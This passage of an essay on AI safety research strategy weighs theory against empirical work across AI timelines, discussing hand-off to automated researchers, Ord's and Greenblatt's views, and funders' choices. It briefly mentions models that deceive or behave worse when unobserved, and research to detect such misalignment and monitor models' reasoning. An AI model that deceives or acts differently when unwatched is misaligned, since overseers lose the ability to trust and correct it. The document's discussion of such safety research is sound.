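AI could greatly shorten the sequence of steps that makes theoretical research slow, which would make theory useful even on timelines that now seem too short for it. But if AI works that fast, it may not need humans to have started the theory beforehand.

Suppose a theory would take people twelve years, and in three years AI arrives that can do the same work several times as fast. The table compares when the theory would be ready if people start now with when it would be ready if they leave all the work to the AI.

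| Speed of AI compared with people | Ready if people start now | Ready if AI does all of it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 years | 9 years | 18 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 years | 5.4 years | 7 months |
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4 months |
| 50 times | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3 weeks |

If the deadline is four years away, a head start from human researchers determines whether the work is finished in time only if AI works between 9 and 12 times as fast as people. Slower AI would miss the deadline even with the head start, and faster AI would meet it without one. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to work on theory for a hand-off.

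Nesov's stronger reason is that human work can improve the direction the AI takes. In the earlier example, a theory has ten plausible approaches and only one works. Suppose the AI has time to explore two before the deadline. If it picks at random, it has a 20% chance of finding the right one. If theorists have correctly ruled out five, the chance is 40%. Even if they sometimes discard the right approach, they help as long as they do so less than half the time, which is how often eliminating five at random would discard it. But if the AI can explore all ten approaches, or can rule out the bad ones within a day, the theorists' work adds nothing.

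The prospect of faster progress favours theory that has clear definitions and many unproved theorems. The learning-theoretic agenda may be a good candidate because it is already mathematical. Its theorists could focus on stating conjectures precisely, explaining why each matters for safety and recording which attempts failed. They can leave the long technical proofs to AI, and may be able to start doing so before the models of 2028 arrive.

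The risk of being superseded is a strong argument against doing work that AI already does well, such as routine proofs, literature reviews and fixes for faults that a benchmark can measure. It is a weaker argument against choosing definitions, finding counterexamples to them, and checking that a formal statement means what people intended. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, concluded that if AI assistance is close, the most important things are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can ultimately work. Both are easier to produce in four years than a complete theory, and they remain useful if AI turns out to be good at almost everything else.

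Theory about whether to trust an AI researcher must be ready before the hand-off, because people need it to decide whether to hand over the work. The Alignment Research Center is attempting something of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on methods for explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour, and on using those explanations to detect misalignment. If the methods are ready in time, developers could use them on the first automated researchers. Asking those researchers to develop the methods instead would require already trusting them, or at least having an independent way to check the methods they produce.

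## Portfolio: dividing effort across timelines and what that means for theory

A field can simultaneously test current models, prepare theory for AI researchers to continue, and keep a few people on work that needs two decades. A single researcher usually has to choose one of these, so advice that suits the field as a whole can be wrong for the next person who joins it.

### Advice for a field and advice for one person

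A field should divide its effort across timelines because returns diminish as more researchers do the same kind of work. If every extra researcher achieved as much as the last, everyone should do whichever kind of work had the highest expected value, even if it was only slightly better. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread effort even if the field cares only about the expected outcome, whereas investors spread their money because they dislike risk.

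Suppose a field has 560 experimenters and 40 theorists. Assume that returns to both kinds of work are logarithmic, and that with equal numbers in each, one more experimenter would be worth twice as much as one more theorist. The best division of these 600 people is then 400 experimenters and 200 theorists. Although most people should do experiments, the next person to join would achieve seven times as much by doing theory (1/40 compared with 2/560).

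Greenblatt's claim that most of the field's talent should target short timelines is also about the best division of effort. To advise the next researcher, we also need to know how effort is divided now. If 70% of the field should target short timelines and 90% already does, the next person should target longer ones. Nobody has measured the current share, and Ord, who suspects it is too high, admits that it is hard to know the full portfolio. Agent foundations groups make up just over 1% of the field by the count given earlier, but such counts don't record which timeline people have in mind when they choose their work.

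One researcher can specialise because one person barely changes these totals. A 41st theorist lowers the value of the next one by only about 2%. Specialising also saves training time. If it takes three years to become productive in either kind of work, someone with twelve years left gets nine productive years from one specialty but only six from two. Personal fit can outweigh the needs of the field, so someone ten times better at experiments than at theory should still do experiments, despite theory's sevenfold advantage.

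A funder who can pay for 200 people has to divide the money between theory and other work, because the 200th theorist will contribute much less than the first. Anyone who gives the same career advice to hundreds of people has a similar problem, since too many may move into theory.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In "Broad Timelines", published in March 2026, Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates for transformative AI rather than have short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree about when it will arrive, so anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that many equally able people, most of whom have wide distributions, are seeing things less clearly.

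He warns policymakers not to choose whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though experts find that outcome credible too. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because he expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world.

Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, since people are least prepared for them. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do much more of this hedging. But he thinks the people already working on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more.

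Slow projects can have large effects because they grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. Ord picked these examples knowing how they turned out, so they show what slow work can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

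He also estimates how much value a slow project loses because AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its value. By the same calculation, a theory that takes twelve years keeps about half.

This counts only the risk of being late. Ord notes that safety work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and work has three times as much leverage if it does. A project that produces results immediately is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while an otherwise equal project that takes five years is worth 0.8. The slow project would have to be 1.75 times as good to match the fast one, compared with 1.25 times without the extra leverage. With a 50% chance of arrival within five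 years, which is Greenblatt's figure for full automation of AI research, it would have to be four times as good.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. With Greenblatt's numbers, the long option would remain best less often. But a gifted mathematician who would make a poor experimenter might easily be more than four times as useful doing theory as doing experiments.

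### How much work carries over

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay but still thinks most people should target short timelines. One reason is that he expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over fairly well, and do little harm, if AI comes late. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to carry over less well if AI comes early.

Several examples support him. Methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors would be useful in 2030 and probably in 2045. A government that passes a law on AI testing can amend it as the technology changes. By contrast, someone working their way up from local politics towards national office, or a theorist whose work needs twelve years, can do little if AI arrives in three years.

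Less alignment research would stay useful if the way people build AI changed. Suppose that in 2034 developers replace today's neural networks with something quite different. A fix for one model's tendency to deceive and a map of the concepts inside a language model would both lose almost all their value. A test of whether a system behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching might survive, because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. Researchers would also keep their skill at designing such tests, and companies might keep their agreements with outside testers.

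The general theorems of agent foundations can still apply if AI designs change, but they may come too late. Experimental work carries over less well to new designs than theory does, but better across different AI arrival dates.

Fast progress can make engineering obsolete even when the design stays the same. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme, which develops mathematical guarantees for AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped the plan because it expected the leading companies' models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and broadened the programme's mathematical tools instead. In this case, faster progress made mathematical work more valuable and machine-learning work less valuable.

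Greenblatt's belief that short-timeline work does little harm is less secure. Ord worries that if people warn of an imminent transformation and nothing dramatic happens for years, others will dismiss their later warnings. He also says anyone who takes long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please today's company leaders and politicians, who may not be in charge when it matters. Greenblatt thinks such effects are worth considering but usually small.

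His claim about transfer seems right for skills, institutions and general methods, but much weaker for findings about particular models. Experimenters who want their work to last should therefore publish methods that others can use on other systems, as well as results about the current one.

### Doing short-timeline work first

Suppose a researcher who could do either experiments or theory thinks AI will arrive in 4 years or in 25. She can start with experiments and turn to theory if AI hasn't arrived after five years. But if she starts with theory and AI arrives in four years, it will be too late to do the experiments. Starting with experiments therefore leaves her a useful choice later, and this option value can justify doing them first even if theory looks slightly better today.

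The exception is work whose steps must be done in order. On Ord's forecast, if a researcher spends five years on experiments before starting a theory that takes twelve years, the theory is about six percentage points less likely to be ready in time. That figure assumes that she does switch. After five years she may have a career in experiments, and there may be nobody left to teach her the theory. If she has only a 50% chance of switching, waiting lowers the chance that the theory is ready in time by more than 25 points.

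She may also find it hard to tell when to switch, because five years without transformative AI don't guarantee fifteen more. Suppose that AI has a 15% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within five years is then 56% today and will still be 56% after a decade without it, so someone who plans to start on theory once short timelines look unlikely would never start.

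A field can avoid this by deciding in advance how many people should do slow work and when others should join them.

### A combined illustration

The following invented numbers compare an empirical project with a theoretical one. Each leverage figure is for one more unit of work, given what other people are doing.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 35% | 25% | |
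| Leverage of the empirical project | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Leverage of the theoretical project | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 |

- Empirical: 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.63
- Theoretical: 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.93

Someone equally good at empirical and theoretical work should choose the empirical project, which is worth about 1.75 times as much. If the chance of a medium timeline stays at 35% and probability shifts from short timelines to long ones, the theory project becomes worth more once the chance of a short timeline falls below about 25%.

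Hand-off has to work extremely well to have the same effect. At the original odds, theory catches up only if AI raises its leverage on a short timeline from 0.2 to about 1.9, almost the 2 it has on a long timeline. If a successful hand-off is worth 2, each of the five conditions from the previous section would need a probability of about 99%.

Improving how well a project's leverage transfers across timelines has a smaller effect. Each project keeps 10% of its best leverage at the opposite end of the range. If the empirical project kept 30% on long timelines, its value would rise by only 0.15, because long timelines are 25% likely.

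A new AI design that came after five years would also not be enough by itself to make the two projects equal in value. Even if it made the empirical project worthless on medium and long timelines, the project would still be worth 1.2. For the two to be equal, there would also have to be about a 23% chance that the design arrived early enough to make the empirical project worthless on a short timeline.

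The theoretical project here is useful only when complete, and its leverage of 0.2 represents a small chance of finishing early. Other kinds of theory have different leverages. Suppose theory with early partial results has a leverage of 1.2 on short timelines, 1.2 on medium and 1 on long. Suppose theory meant to guide AI researchers has 1.5, 1 and 0.5, assuming a 50% chance that AI can use the guidance and needs it. The next table gives the expected value of each project after one change at a time.

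| Change to the example | Empirical | Theory with early results | Theory useful only when complete | Theory to guide AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| AI comes later: 25% short, 30% medium, 45% long | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| AI comes earlier: 65% short, 20% medium, 15% long | 2.20 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Little can avert disaster on short timelines: all short leverages fall by 90% | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
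| New AI design after five years: empirical work and early-results theory lose half their medium and long leverage | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Others will do most long-timeline work anyway: all long leverages fall by 75% | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Hand-off works: short leverage rises to 1.9 for the first two kinds of theory, and theory to guide AI doubles in value | 1.63 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.15 |
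| Too many people already do empirical work: its leverage halves | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

Theory that is useful only when complete is a better choice than the empirical project if AI comes later, if little can avert disaster on short timelines, or if many people are already doing empirical work. It compares worst with the empirical project if other people will do the long-timeline work anyway.

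Theory meant to guide AI researchers is the only kind that gains noticeably from earlier timelines, and it gains most from a successful hand-off. But the table covers only the case where AI needs the guidance and can use it. Otherwise, this theory is worth nothing. Theory with early results depends least on these assumptions, and it is the best of the three in the original example.

Crowding alone is enough to make every kind of theory better than the empirical project. Someone can therefore accept a 40% chance of a short timeline, doubt that AI will ever finish human theories, and still advise the next researcher to do theory, but they would need evidence that researchers have already used up the best opportunities in empirical work.

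### How funders of theory explain their choices

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute set up the fund because methods that work for today's models may stop working as systems become more capable. That could happen on any timeline. The institute received more than 800 applications and judged them partly on whether anyone could act on the results.

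Two of the funded projects show what this means for theory. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how incentives and information could help control AI systems, including what an AI should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make training results easier to predict. They will test it at meaningful scale during the project. Neither team has to complete a theory of agency before developers can use its work.

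The fund also looks for ideas that existing alignment researchers lack. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups open questions by discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists can start with their own subject.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, of the total. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that fundamental breakthroughs may change the alignment problem, and that somebody should support research that would matter if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. OpenAI wants some of that work to be independent of its own approach, so that they don't both fail for the same reason. It also thinks outsiders are at no disadvantage in many kinds of research, but that companies are better placed for work that needs their best models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI makes this case for hedging against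 a change of design while warning that AI may advance very quickly.

ARIA supports theoretical research because it expects AI to use the results. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the programme's revised plan, which moves £18 million from training AI models to mathematical tools. Researchers are trying to build a common mathematical language for systems such as power grids, in which software, physical processes, chance and neural networks interact. AI agents would write most of the models and proofs, while people checked the specifications and assumptions. The programme ends in 2027, but Ammann calls the theory and infrastructure "long-horizon technical bets" and expects other people to build the most important applications after it ends.

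ARIA's plan shows how to prepare theory for a hand-off by treating AI as the theory's main user from the start. The plan also seeks early results. ARIA expects AI to change society sooner, so it favours computer security, where researchers quickly learn whether something works. Its leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall mathematically proven to be correct.

Shorter timelines have changed how staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, look for projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff now spend more of their time identifying critical gaps and recruiting people to fill them, and they closed one open call for proposals to make time for this. Their examples include a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring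 of models' written reasoning and technology for verifying agreements. This approach suits urgent needs that a funder can already describe, but a theorist with an unfamiliar idea may depend more on open calls.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical research in areas it thought had high leverage for understanding and controlling AI. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* includes theoretical work on why training favours some solutions over others, conceptual work on the risks, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Discrete projects would typically last 6 to 24 months, so a theory that took twelve years to develop would need at least six such grants in a row. A reader commenting on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* regretted that so little of the call concerned alignment itself and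 expected little from the moonshots.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to asking what the next dollar would do. It bases its grants on estimates of the marginal utility of giving to each organisation, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The recommended recipients included the Agent Foundations Field Network. An evaluator could support that grant while believing that most of the field should do something else.

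Some of this support may be hard to renew. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* is closed to applications, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to independent researchers, is in a transitional period and may pay late. A funding gap of a year or two matters little to a theorist who can publish useful results between grants, but it could break up a group that needs to keep the same people for a decade.
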